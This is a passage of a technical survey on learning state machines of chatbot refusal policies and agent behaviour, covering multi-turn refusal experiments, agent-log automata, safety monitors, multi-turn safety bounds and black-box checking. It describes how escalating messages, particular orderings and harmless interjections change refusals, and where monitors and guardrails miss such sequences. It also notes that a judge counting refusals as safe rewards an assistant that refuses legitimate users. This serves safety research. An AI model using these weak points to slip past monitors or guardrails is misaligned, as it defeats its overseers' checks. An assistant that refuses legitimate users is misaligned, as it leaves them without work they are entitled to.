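GPT-5.6 Sol reached the end in 54.7% of its 150 conversations. Under a constant chance, s would be about 0.94 and the average about 7.3. Sol's actual average must be at least 8.17, the average for GPT-5.6 Luna, which Nepal and colleagues rank below it. In the 68 conversations where Sol stopped, it must have continued through about six declines on average, compared with four under a constant chance. Sol therefore seems more likely to stop late in the conversation than early.

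A constant chance fits Luna fairly well. Luna reached the end in 66.0% of conversations, and in the others it continued through an average of 4.6 declines, close to the expected 4.2.

Sol's pattern could come from a counter with some randomness, or from a chatbot that reacts to a particular late wording. The script can't separate the two because its ten declines are worded differently and always come in the same order. The seventh, for example, is "I'd rather just keep talking to you", and the ninth is "I don't want to talk to someone else about this". Shuffling the declines would distinguish the two explanations. Replacing some of them with neutral messages would show whether the chatbot counts declines or just responds to the length of the conversation.

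With shuffled declines, the experimenter can estimate the chance of stopping at each position, using only conversations that have lasted that long. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, use a suitable model for a game in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The log-odds of stopping at step t are

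αₜ + Xβ,

where αₜ is a separate term for each step and Xβ covers the experimental conditions. Adding the wording of the decline to X would separate its effect from the effect of position. If the αₜ terms are all about equal, the chance of stopping is constant. A sharp rise at one step suggests a counter with a limit, and a gradual rise suggests that each decline adds a little to the chance of stopping.

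The analysis should treat each chatbot separately, because mixing different systems can look like a change over time. In the reward game, 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the start. If that rate had stayed constant, 72% would have taken it within 20 steps, but fewer than 18% did. The results combine eight families of models, some of which stop early much more often than others. The agents that stop easily drop out first, so the remaining agents appear to become more patient even if no agent changes. Mixing makes early stops more common, so it can't explain the late stops of GPT-5.6 Sol.

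*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long nine models kept to a correct answer while a user challenged it up to eight times. The risk of the first wrong answer changed over the turns. Dropping a refusal is a different behaviour, but it also involves a model giving way under repeated pressure, so a changing risk would not be unusual there.

If the judge occasionally misses a recommendation, the script ends, so a chatbot that would never have stopped can appear to have a constant chance of stopping. A second judge found a recommendation in 11.4% of the replies that had ended the series of declines. Empty replies have the same effect. They ended 12 conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and excluding those raised its average from 9.33 to 9.75. For a chatbot that rarely stops, such errors could account for most of the apparent stops.

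After the declines, the user changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbot later recommended help again in 53.6% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 76.0% of its conversations, although it had almost always stopped at the first decline. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.3%. A state machine for Opus 5.5 therefore needs an arrow from "stopped" back to "recommending".

The chatbots also continued to respond to how serious the disclosure had been. They returned to the recommendation in 68.4% of conversations that began with a stated intention to act, compared with 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead. This gap of 28.4 points is well above the 9.3 points that Alergia's test requires with 850 conversations in each group. The messages about medieval history were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from earlier in the conversation. A machine with only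 the states "recommending" and "stopped" could not represent this difference, because neither state records the severity of the first message.

The results may soon be out of date. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in every pair. In both OpenAI pairs, the average fell by about half between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which came out less than three months apart. An experimenter would have to repeat at least part of the learning for each new version.

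## State machines built from the logs of language-model agents

In the experiments on refusals and declined help, researchers chose the messages each chatbot received. Most published state machines of language-model systems come instead from passive learning on logs of agents doing their usual tasks. These agents typically use tools, such as a command line or an airline's booking system, so their logs contain actions and results as well as conversation.

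### Categories proposed by a language model

*ATLAS* comes closest to the methods in earlier sections. Its agent looks for weaknesses in practice computers, and the researchers recorded 20 runs on each of 12 computers, with at most 20 turns per run. A turn consists of a command and the computer's output. The wording varies too much from run to run for direct comparison, so a language model translates the turns into symbols in three steps:

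1. It reads the runs in batches and proposes categories for the commands and outputs. An output category records how useful the output was and what it concerned.
2. It receives the full list of categories and merges those with similar meanings.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every turn a pair of categories from the merged list.

Alergia then arranges the translated runs in a tree and merges histories whose continuations are similar enough to pass its statistical test. The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. It is like a Markov decision process without inputs.

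The chain shows patterns that no single transcript can. In one scenario, after finding the decisive information, the agent finished the task immediately in only 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. The chains can be large, but the researchers reduced one from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success.

They also used the chains to guide smaller language models. A program followed the chain alongside the small model and suggested one step at a time. This raised the success rate of a model with 14 billion parameters from 1.7% to 38.3%, while a summary of the most common successful path raised it to only 11.7%. The states therefore carry useful information, but this result doesn't show whether the probabilities hold for new runs. For a 57-state chain, twenty runs of at most 20 turns provide at most about seven turns per state on average, which is little data for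 estimating probabilities.

For a refusal policy, the second step is the riskiest because it merges categories with similar meanings, even if they affect the chatbot's later replies differently. In the example of the threatening letter, a language model could reasonably label both the dosing question and the threat "borderline request, refused", although only the threat changes the later replies. An experimenter who suspects such a mistake can relabel the stored text, but the logs may contain too few conversations of each kind to confirm the mistake.

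### States inferred from what happens next

The three-state assistant from the L* example shows what Alergia can find. It answers a borderline request (r) if the user has opened with a professional context (c). If the request comes first, the assistant refuses it and keeps refusing even if the user then gives the context.

Suppose 900 logged conversations begin c, r and 100 begin r, c, r. Just before the final r of these openings, the user has given a context and the assistant has replied politely in all 1,000 conversations. A method that treats this latest event as the state predicts that the assistant will answer the next borderline request 90% of the time. Alergia compares what followed each history and keeps the two as separate states, because their answer rates are 100% and 0%. At α = 0.05, three conversations in the smaller group would be enough to separate them.

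The main advantage of inferring states this way is that nobody has to know in advance what the assistant remembers, but it takes much more data when replies are random. If 20 runs are split evenly between two histories, the test detects only gaps of at least 86 percentage points. With logs as small as those in *ATLAS*, Alergia will therefore merge many histories that differ.

A Markov chain also mixes the user's choices with the assistant's. If users mostly ask something harmless after a refusal, the chain will show that answers usually follow refusals, even if the assistant never answers a request it has refused. *ATLAS* suggests IoAlergia, which keeps inputs separate from outputs, as an extension, but learning from chat logs would require it from the start.

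### States declared in advance

An expert can instead decide what counts as a state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this with yes-or-no conditions taken from a safety rule, and each combination of answers is a state. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

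The program counts how often one state followed another in the recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", so that transition has a probability of about 17%. During a new run, the monitor uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

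Wang and colleagues first tested the monitor on simulated driving with Apollo, a system that contains no language model. The monitor warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. Its false-alarm rate on safe runs was 0% with θ = 0.3, 75% with θ = 0.5 and 100% with θ = 0.7. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but with θ = 0.7. With θ = 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second ahead.

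The second test used a simulated household agent run by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but also most successful ones. The warning was a better compromise.

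Each chain was built from only 30 runs per scenario or task. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee on the predicted probabilities would require at least 185 runs. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the declared state contained everything relevant about the past, an assumption they name as a main threat to their results.

The assumption would easily fail for refusals. For the three-state assistant, an expert might declare the conditions "the user has given a professional context" and "the assistant has refused something". Both are true after r, c and after r, b, c, where b is a harmless question. But the assistant refuses the next borderline request after r, c and answers it after r, b, c, because the harmless question ended its caution. The expert would have to know about this effect to declare the right condition, and the purpose of learning the machine is to find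 such effects.

### The latest activity as the state

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) define a state even more simply in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They convert each message or tool call into one of a small set of activities, and the latest activity is the state. An agent with 24 activities therefore has 25 states, including the starting state. Their program draws an arrow wherever one activity followed another, then removes most arrows for transitions that occurred only once. It uses both successful and failed runs and takes a fraction of a second.

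Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, on average. On eight of the datasets, the researchers compared them with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that stores typical sequences from successful runs. GPT-4.1-mini had to predict the agent's next activity with help from one or the other:

| Dataset | States | Correct with workflow memory | Correct with state machine |
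|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 25 | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27 | 55.0% | 70.7% |
| SWE-agent (programming) | 25 | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| SWE-smith (programming) | 10 | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| ATBench (safety tests) | 15 | 47.8% | 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 18 | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 19 | 52.9% | 65.1% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 43 | 28.5% | 45.6% |

The state machine did better on all eight, and significantly better on six. Two rows warrant caution because the researchers used the retail data to choose how to present the machine to the model, and the perfect score on SWE-smith is hard to reconcile with the 86% that their small neural networks reached on the same dataset.

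The machines also helped to predict which runs would fail. Cho and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method averaged 0.817 across five datasets, compared with 0.641 for their own version of ProbGuard. These datasets had no expert conditions to define ProbGuard's states, so they used the activities instead, which means ProbGuard was not tested at its best. Both methods then had almost the same states, so most of the gap probably comes from the extra measurements in the newer method, such as message lengths and error rates.

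The next activity depends on more than the latest one. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity was 1.06 bits given the latest activity and 0.80 bits given the latest two. Alergia can represent such dependence, and its machines had up to six times as many states as machines that track only the latest activity. But failure predictions from Alergia's machines were worse on eight of nine datasets, which the researchers attribute to having fewer observations per state.

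For refusals, however, the coarse state can produce a false path. In the three-state assistant, one conversation contains "r refused" followed by "c answered", and another contains "c answered" followed by "r answered". The machine joins them into a path that the assistant never follows, in which a refused user explains her profession and then gets an answer.

Such a machine can also make different policies look alike. On τ²-bench, a single machine built from the runs of four language models fitted every run of each model. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the agents' behaviour more than the model does. But the machine shows which activities can follow each other, and the models differed in how often one activity followed another. In Jordan's experiment, an earlier large request made Opus 5 answer more often and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer far less often. Diagrams of the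 two models would have nearly the same arrows, and only the probabilities would show that the models react in opposite ways.

### AgentEval's graphs and tests

AgentEval, the tool by Lin and colleagues described in the first section, is only partly passive, because it chooses what to say to the agent. It begins with four planned conversations: one to ask what the agent can do, two to carry out ordinary tasks, and one to repeat an earlier request and see whether the agent treats it the same way. For the remaining conversations, a language model picks behaviour to test that the earlier ones covered poorly.

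For each activity in the graph, a language model then writes a test that replays the route to that point and changes something there, such as asking for a cancellation before the agent has looked up the booking. The researchers tried this on customer-service agents for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. Up to 50 tests per agent covered an average of 39 to 46 different points where the agent should check something. Tests written by a language model that read the same conversations but didn't have the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer points. The smallest difference is well within the variation between repetitions.

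Lin and colleagues also planted faults in the agents. The tests detected an average of 28 of 32 faults in the agents' written rules and 17 of 29 in their tools. In one fault that was already there, the shop's agent refused to show a user another customer's order, but its refusal revealed that customer's user ID and part of the shipping address. A judge that labels replies only by whether the assistant refused would miss this leak.

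*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, found that the categories were too coarse because one node of the graph can cover several policy conditions. The model that writes the tests then has to guess which condition to test and what the agent should do. In 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests, the expected behaviour did not come from the agent's instructions, tools or knowledge base.

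The new method extracts conditions from the agent's own replies, since agents often explain why they refuse. For example, a bank's agent may state that it can raise a card's daily limit only once in 24 hours. The method then writes some tests that meet the condition and others that violate it. It detected all eight planted faults in the airline agent, compared with five for AgentEval, though it used more than three times as many tests. An experimenter learning a refusal policy could also use such explanations to help choose which histories to compare, but would still have to check each explanation, since it may not be the real reason for the refusal.

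### Two objections to asking questions

These projects avoid active learning, even though it can find states that logs miss. Lin and colleagues' objection that a conversational agent doesn't answer queries applies only to equivalence queries, as the first section explained. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes a membership query to a black-box system as a test run on that system.

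AgentEval would need some changes to run a membership query, which needs messages fixed in advance. Its language model writes each message in response to the agent's last reply, so two conversations with the same aim can contain different inputs. The reset must also restore any data the agent has changed. This is easy on a benchmark, but a real airline would need a test copy of its booking system.

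Nobody can confirm that a graph built from logs is complete either, so the lack of a true equivalence query is no reason to prefer such a graph.

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, argue that an agent that operates live software "cannot be queried thousands of times" because each query is slow and expensive. Their method instead merges two to ten successful runs and identifies the steps that every successful path must include. They tried it on an agent that tested a code editor extension by operating the editor's screen. Given three successful runs, the method correctly classified the other 25 runs as passed or failed, though all the product failures came from one artificial bug. The method treats any step that a successful run can skip as optional. It would therefore ignore a refusal that occurred in only some successful runs, though a refusal experiment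 needs to explain that variation.

Their objection is stronger for agents that click through live programs than for chatbots. Jordan's main comparison took more than 20,000 conversations. AgentEval itself needed about 1,100 to 2,200 model calls for each round of testing, including the tester's own, and finished in under two hours on average. With random replies, however, the earlier estimates for a ten-state policy started at 76,000 conversations. At that scale the objection is reasonable for chatbots too, so an experimenter should start with a small alphabet and repeat only the comparisons that remain unclear.

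### What logs leave out

Logs take no extra effort to collect, but ordinary users rarely send the sequences that distinguish two states. Suppose that one logged conversation in 1,000 begins r, c, r, the sequence that exposes the third state of the invented assistant. We would need about 3,000 logs for a 95% chance of seeing the sequence at least once, and about 6,300 for the same chance of seeing it at least three times, as Alergia needed above. An active learner can run the sequence in one conversation, but something still has to lead it to try that sequence.

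Cho and colleagues give a general formula for their own machines. If the full machine has r arrows and each appears in at least a share p of runs, the probability of having seen them all is at least 1 − δ after

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

runs. For 51 arrows that each appear in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs give a probability of 95%. The formula requires independent runs and a value for p, which the logs can't supply for arrows that never appeared. If no user ever tries a sequence, p is zero and no number of logs is enough.

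The logs alone may not show whether a missing arrow means the transition is impossible or just untried. For an agent that chooses its own actions, a missing arrow is some evidence, since the agent could have taken that action each time it visited the state and never did. In a conversation, the user chooses the next message, so if nobody made a borderline request in a certain state, the logs contain no information about how the assistant would respond to one there. A diagram of a refusal policy should therefore mark untried inputs separately from replies that never occurred despite many attempts.

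Wang and colleagues can fill such gaps by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that an expert considers possible. For example, after 30 real observations of a state with five possible successors, a successor that never appeared gets a probability of 1/35, or about 3%. This prevents the monitor from treating rare events as impossible, but the 3% comes from the imaginary observations rather than the agent's behaviour.

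In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every regular language from examples of its sequences alone, even with unlimited examples, because a machine that allows too much will never conflict with the examples. Chat logs are slightly more informative than such examples, because a logged refusal also shows that the assistant did not answer that request on that occasion. This helps only with messages that users sent.

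A state machine learned from logs can also contain states that the assistant doesn't have. Suppose an assistant ignores the history and refuses severe requests 90% of the time and mild ones 10% of the time. Half of its users send only severe requests and the other half only mild ones, but the log puts both kinds in a single category. The assistant then refuses 82% of requests that follow a refusal and 18% of those that follow an answer, because most refusals go to users who send severe requests. Alergia would separate the two histories, and more logs would only strengthen the evidence for the split. If an experimenter instead sends the same severe request after a refusal and after an answer, the assistant refuses it 90% of the time in both cases.

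## Safety guarantees over several turns

Some researchers assume a state structure for conversations, rather than learning one as the methods described so far do, and calculate from it how likely the assistant is to stay safe for a given number of turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) present one such framework, MTCR, in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They aim to find a lower bound on the probability that all of an assistant's first k replies are safe when the user, within certain limits, chooses every message to make that as unlikely as possible.

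### Multiplying the worst turn

The simplest bound uses only the probability of a safe reply at the worst turn. If every reply is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then k replies are all safe with probability at least p to the power k. With p = 0.95, the bound is about 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20. It is weak because it treats every turn as if it came at the most dangerous point of the conversation.

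In an invented example, conversations with an assistant are either everyday or clinical:

| Turn | Lowest chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|
| stays in everyday conversation | 99% |
| stays in clinical conversation | 97% |
| changes from everyday to clinical | 85% |

The worst turn is the change of subject, so the simple bound for ten turns is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. If a conversation that becomes clinical always stays clinical, the worst path makes that change on the first turn, and the bound rises to 0.85 × 0.97⁹, or 65%.

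MTCR applies this reasoning to any number of modes, which are regions of similar conversations. For each mode, it takes the lowest probability that the next reply is safe and the conversation stays in the mode. For each possible change of mode, it takes the lowest probability of a safe reply. It multiplies these probabilities along each path through the modes, and the guarantee is the smallest product. A program can find this by recording, after each turn, the smallest product among the paths that reach each mode. If modes overlap, MTCR divides the result by the largest number of modes that share a point.

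The improvement depends on how often the mode can change. If the mode in the invented conversation could also change back, with an 85% chance of a safe reply when it did, the worst path would change mode every turn and the bound would again be 20%. With at most three changes, the bound would be 50%.

Liu and colleagues also assume few changes of mode when they show that modes raise the bound. In their example, 20 turns with three changes give a bound of 24%, compared with 12% from multiplying the worst turn's probability over all 20 turns. However, they set the worst turn at 90% even though they set a turn that changes the mode at 70%. If the worst turn is 70%, the multiplication gives less than 0.1%, so modes help far more than in the example. A similar mismatch explains why modes lower the bound for ten turns in their simulations.

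They also prove that no better bound is possible without some structure. If each reply is safe with probability p regardless of the history, the chance that k replies are all safe is exactly p^k. This case is the one-state baseline from earlier sections.

### Safety persistence

The second component of MTCR measures safety as a distance. A program turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, which represents a point in a space with safe and unsafe regions. The safety margin is the distance from this point to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, for every safe point and every message the user may send, there is a probability of at least β that the next point is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. With α = 0.1, ten turns that each keep this fraction leave at least about 35% of the original margin.

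It follows that k replies are all safe with probability at least βᵏ. A weaker bound, 1 − k(1 − β), is easier to use for planning. With β = 0.98, this bound gives a probability of at least 90% that all replies over five turns are safe.

Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, β can't be greater than p, though they present this bound as an improvement for that case. Every turn that meets the persistence condition is also a safe turn, so the chance of a safe turn is at least β everywhere, including at the worst point. Persistence may help to explain why an assistant stays safe, but it can't give a higher bound than the worst turn does. For LLaMA-2, they estimate β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, so the difference must come from how they estimated the two values.

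The formula that combines modes with persistence has a similar problem. It equals the bound from modes alone, multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it can't exceed that bound. Yet the reported figures for LLaMA-2 over five turns are 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone, which the formulas can't produce from a single set of estimates.

### Bounds for six models

To find modes, the researchers grouped 500 safe conversations into four clusters of similar text. They then estimated the probabilities from 100 altered messages per mode. For comparison, they ran 100 test conversations in each setting, using templates that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful request:

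| Model | MTCR bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Worst turn multiplied, 10 turns | MTCR bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 18% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 65% | 12% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 62% | 11% | 18% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 36% | 55% | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 46% | 5% | 8% | 30% |

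The MTCR bounds are higher than the simple ones but still low: the best guarantee for ten turns is 32%. Measured safety was always above the bound, but the tests covered only a few kinds of conversation, so they can't confirm a claim about the worst case.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions, the most restrictive being that the user changes at most five characters of a reference message. It therefore covers misspellings of a scripted message, while the learners in earlier sections also choose which message comes next. Liu and colleagues say that the guarantee does not formally cover conversations that escalate, including those in the table.

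The modes must also cover every safe conversation, but each region leaves out the tenth of its cluster farthest from the centre. The researchers also note that modes found in safe conversations may not cover the places an attack leads to. Using more modes does not necessarily solve this. With eight modes instead of four, the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2 fell from 36% to 25% because the regions overlapped.

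A mode groups conversations by their text, so it differs from a Myhill–Nerode state, which groups them by what the assistant will do next. In the three-state assistant from the L* example, the histories (r, c) and (c, r) contain the same messages and might fall in one mode, but the assistant refuses the next borderline request after the first and answers it after the second. The bound still holds if the mode's figure is the worst over all the conversations in it. But the researchers estimated that figure as the share of safe replies to random alterations, an average that could miss a rare bad case.

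The sample size alone limits what such a method can guarantee. If all 100 sampled replies in a mode are safe, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe replies is 96.4%. At that rate, the chance that ten turns are all safe is 69%. Guaranteeing 90% over ten turns would need at least 351 sampled replies, all safe, for each estimated rate on the path.

The default judge in these experiments counts refusals as safe, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. A safety bound can't show whether an assistant also refuses legitimate users.

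### Random paths through a graph of questions

A different kind of guarantee needs no assumption about the assistant's states. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing tests of language models with statistical guarantees. One of their programs re-creates an earlier test of multi-turn safety:

1. The experimenter collects questions that might draw harmful replies and makes each one a node in a graph. Edges join questions with closely related meanings, as measured by a text-similarity program.
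2. The program draws a random path that visits no question twice. It asks the model these questions in order, in one conversation.
3. The conversation counts as a failure if any reply is harmful.
4. After many independent conversations, the program calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate.

The interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. After x failures in n conversations, the upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of x or more failures is 2.5%. For ten failures in 200 conversations, the interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for refusal rates, would give a margin of 9.6 percentage points on either side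 of the observed 5%.

With no failures in 200 conversations, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 1.8%, so it can't show that rare failures exist. Nazeri and colleagues address this for a single fixed prompt with a program that searches the tree of possible replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, because any harmful replies the program missed would only add to it. The method needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations, so an outsider can't use it on most chatbots.

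The Lumos graph somewhat resembles a state machine, but its nodes are the user's questions, not states learned from the assistant's replies. The choice of graph determines what the interval covers. This graph contains only questions that might draw harmful replies, so a harmless question or a professional context never comes between them. Its edges join similar questions, which rules out an abrupt change of subject. A path also can't repeat a question, so the sequence r, c, r, which exposed the third state of the invented assistant, never occurs. An experimenter could include such sequences by writing a program with other nodes and edges, but would first need to suspect that they matter.

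The interval also describes an average over paths, whereas MTCR is meant to cover the worst one. Suppose the graph has 1,000 equally likely paths and the model always fails on exactly one. The failure rate is 0.1%, and a random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of missing the failing path, but someone who knew that path could make the model fail every time.

### A risk score for the whole session

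Modes and graphs divide conversations into separate pieces, but risk may build up gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for cases where each turn looks acceptable on its own but the conversation as a whole breaks the rules. For instance, eight messages might each score at most 0.3 on a filter that blocks at 0.5, while the session's score reaches 0.7, above its threshold of 0.6.

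The proposed guardrail updates the session score after every turn. The simplest version of the score is a weighted average of measures of drift in meaning, disclosure and softening refusals. When the score crosses the threshold, the system can warn the user, log the session or switch to a stricter policy.

The researchers needed harmful and harmless conversations of equal length to test such a score. In one existing dataset, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so counting messages separated them perfectly. The researchers therefore built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user messages.

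The weighted average had an AUROC of about 0.60 on a reworded version of this benchmark, not far above chance. A small neural network that used the history of the session did better. It was trained only on generated conversations, but reached 0.919 on a separate set with attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads the whole transcript, reached 0.997 on the same set. These results support judging the conversation as a whole, but they don't show that one running score captures the risk.

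### A formula for tipping points

Two physicists at George Washington University also describe the change from acceptable to harmful replies with a continuous quantity. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* reported in October 2026 that their study had appeared in the journal *Patterns*. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, had set out a formula of this kind in February. It estimates n\*, the number of desirable outputs a model will produce before the first undesirable one:

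n\* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)],

rounded up, with a minimum of zero. Each Pᵢ is a vector that represents one piece of the conversation so far. B and D are the average vectors for examples of desirable and undesirable text, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they align. The formula applies when B·D is greater than B·B. Otherwise, a model that starts with desirable output can keep producing it indefinitely.

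The numerator is a running score. Each piece of the conversation raises it if the piece aligns more with B than with D, and lowers it if the piece aligns more with D. With Johnson and Huo's illustrative two-dimensional vectors and T = 1, a conversation with two neutral pieces gives n\* = 2. Adding two pieces that align more with D lowers n\* to 1, while adding two that align more with B instead raises it to 4.

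They tested the formula on six small models, using prompts on topics such as whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come at once or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13, so the formula did better by only three cases. At least one of the models, GPT-2, had no safety training, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

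Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from real conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable when the share of undesirable content so far was larger (odds ratio 4.7) and when the latest user message was undesirable (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made no significant difference. Johnson and Huo argue that these results rule out first-order Markov accounts, in which only the latest turn matters.

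The argument counts against machines whose state is just the latest activity, like those Cho and colleagues built from agent logs, but not against finite machines in general, because a state can summarize the whole conversation. As with the mixed severe and mild requests in the previous section, differences between the conversations could also produce this pattern in the logs even if the chatbot ignores the history.

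Reordering a saved conversation could test the running score more directly. The formula is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't affect n\*. With a stateless interface, an experimenter could save a transcript, reorder its complete exchanges, including the model's replies, and send the same final request after each version. If the refusal rates differ, a sum isn't enough to describe the history. Live Science reports that the order of the prompts changed the answers in the physicists' study. This doesn't refute the formula, because reordering the prompts can also change the model's replies, which add their own terms to the sum.

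### What a running score looks like to a learner

Suppose an assistant keeps a risk score that starts at 0. Each borderline request adds 0.2 and each harmless message subtracts 0.1, but the score never falls below 0. The assistant answers everything until the score reaches 1, and from then on it refuses everything.

The score can take ten values below 1, from 0 to 0.9. Any two of them have a distinguishing suffix. For example, after a harmless message and four borderline requests, a score of 0.3 reaches 1, while a score of 0.2 reaches only 0.9. The smallest correct Mealy machine therefore has 11 states, which form a chain. A borderline request moves the conversation two steps forward, and a harmless message moves it one step back.

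If a harmless message subtracted 0.01 instead, the chain would have 101 states. The limit on queries for L#, with counterexamples of up to 20 messages, would rise from 457 to 31,417. If the changes in the score could be arbitrarily small, the chain would have infinitely many states, and no finite machine would be exact. The register automata described earlier don't solve this, because they can store and compare values but not add them.

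The chain is also hard to discover. All its states except the last give the same reply to any single message that doesn't take the score to 1. In a new conversation, a one-state machine that always answers correctly predicts the replies to every sequence of up to four messages. Of the 32 possible sequences of five, only the one made up entirely of borderline requests produces a refusal. A learner that found this sequence might first propose a simple counter, and would need further tests to discover that harmless messages partly undo the count.

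Real assistants' refusal rates may rise gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. The number of states in the learned chain then depends on how much data the experimenter collects, even if the assistant is the same. With 185 conversations per history, Alergia's test separates refusal rates only if they are about 20 percentage points apart, so a single continuation can distinguish at most six groups of histories. With 738 conversations per history, the required gap is ten points, and the same continuation can distinguish up to 11 groups.

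A short chain may still be good enough for a reviewer who wants to know roughly when refusals begin. The experimenter could divide the score into ten intervals and treat each as a state. But two histories in the same interval can move to different intervals after the same message, so the transitions would need probabilities. Small differences would also add up over a long conversation and make the machine less accurate. Comparing machines with five, ten and 20 states on held-out conversations would show whether more states improve the predictions. If accuracy keeps rising slowly as the number of states grows, a running score is probably a better description than a small set of states.

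## An audit that learns and checks at the same time

A reviewer often has a narrower question than how the whole refusal policy works. An online shop, for example, may want to know whether any conversation leads its assistant to give out another customer's address. In 1999, Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, a method for answering such questions. It checks every machine the learner proposes for violations of a rule, including early ones that are mostly wrong.

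### Checking a machine before it is complete

The method repeats four steps:

1. The learner proposes a machine based on the replies so far.
2. A model checker, a program that examines every path through a machine, looks for a path that breaks the rule.
3. If there is one, the experimenter runs the same inputs on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, the audit has found a real violation. Otherwise the inputs are a counterexample, and the learner uses them to correct the machine.
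4. If no path breaks the rule, the experimenter tests the machine in the usual way, and any disagreement goes back to the learner.

In earlier sections, most of the effort went into finding counterexamples. Step 3 often supplies one for the price of a single run.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, compared black-box checking with learning the full machine before checking it. They used simulations of 77 protocol implementations and controllers. Black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries that full learning needed. Most of the reduction came from testing, which took 1.9% as many queries, while learning took 27.2% as many. One controller had 3,966 states, but learned machines with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules.

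A machine with so few states is enough because a violation is a single path through it. The machine only has to be right about the states along that path, and running the path on the real system shows whether it is.

However, the 3.4% applies only to rules that the systems broke. If an assistant never gives an unsafe answer, the learner finds no violation to stop at and continues until its budget runs out.

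Checking a stricter rule can also speed up the search. In *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) had the model checker look for violations of a stricter rule whenever the machine satisfied the original one. The stricter rule is easier to break, so the model checker finds more paths to try on the real system, and each can expose a mistake in the machine. On a simulated automatic transmission, this made the search up to 66% faster. For the shop's assistant, the stricter rule might forbid even a partial answer to a request for an address.

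### Finding the most dangerous strategy

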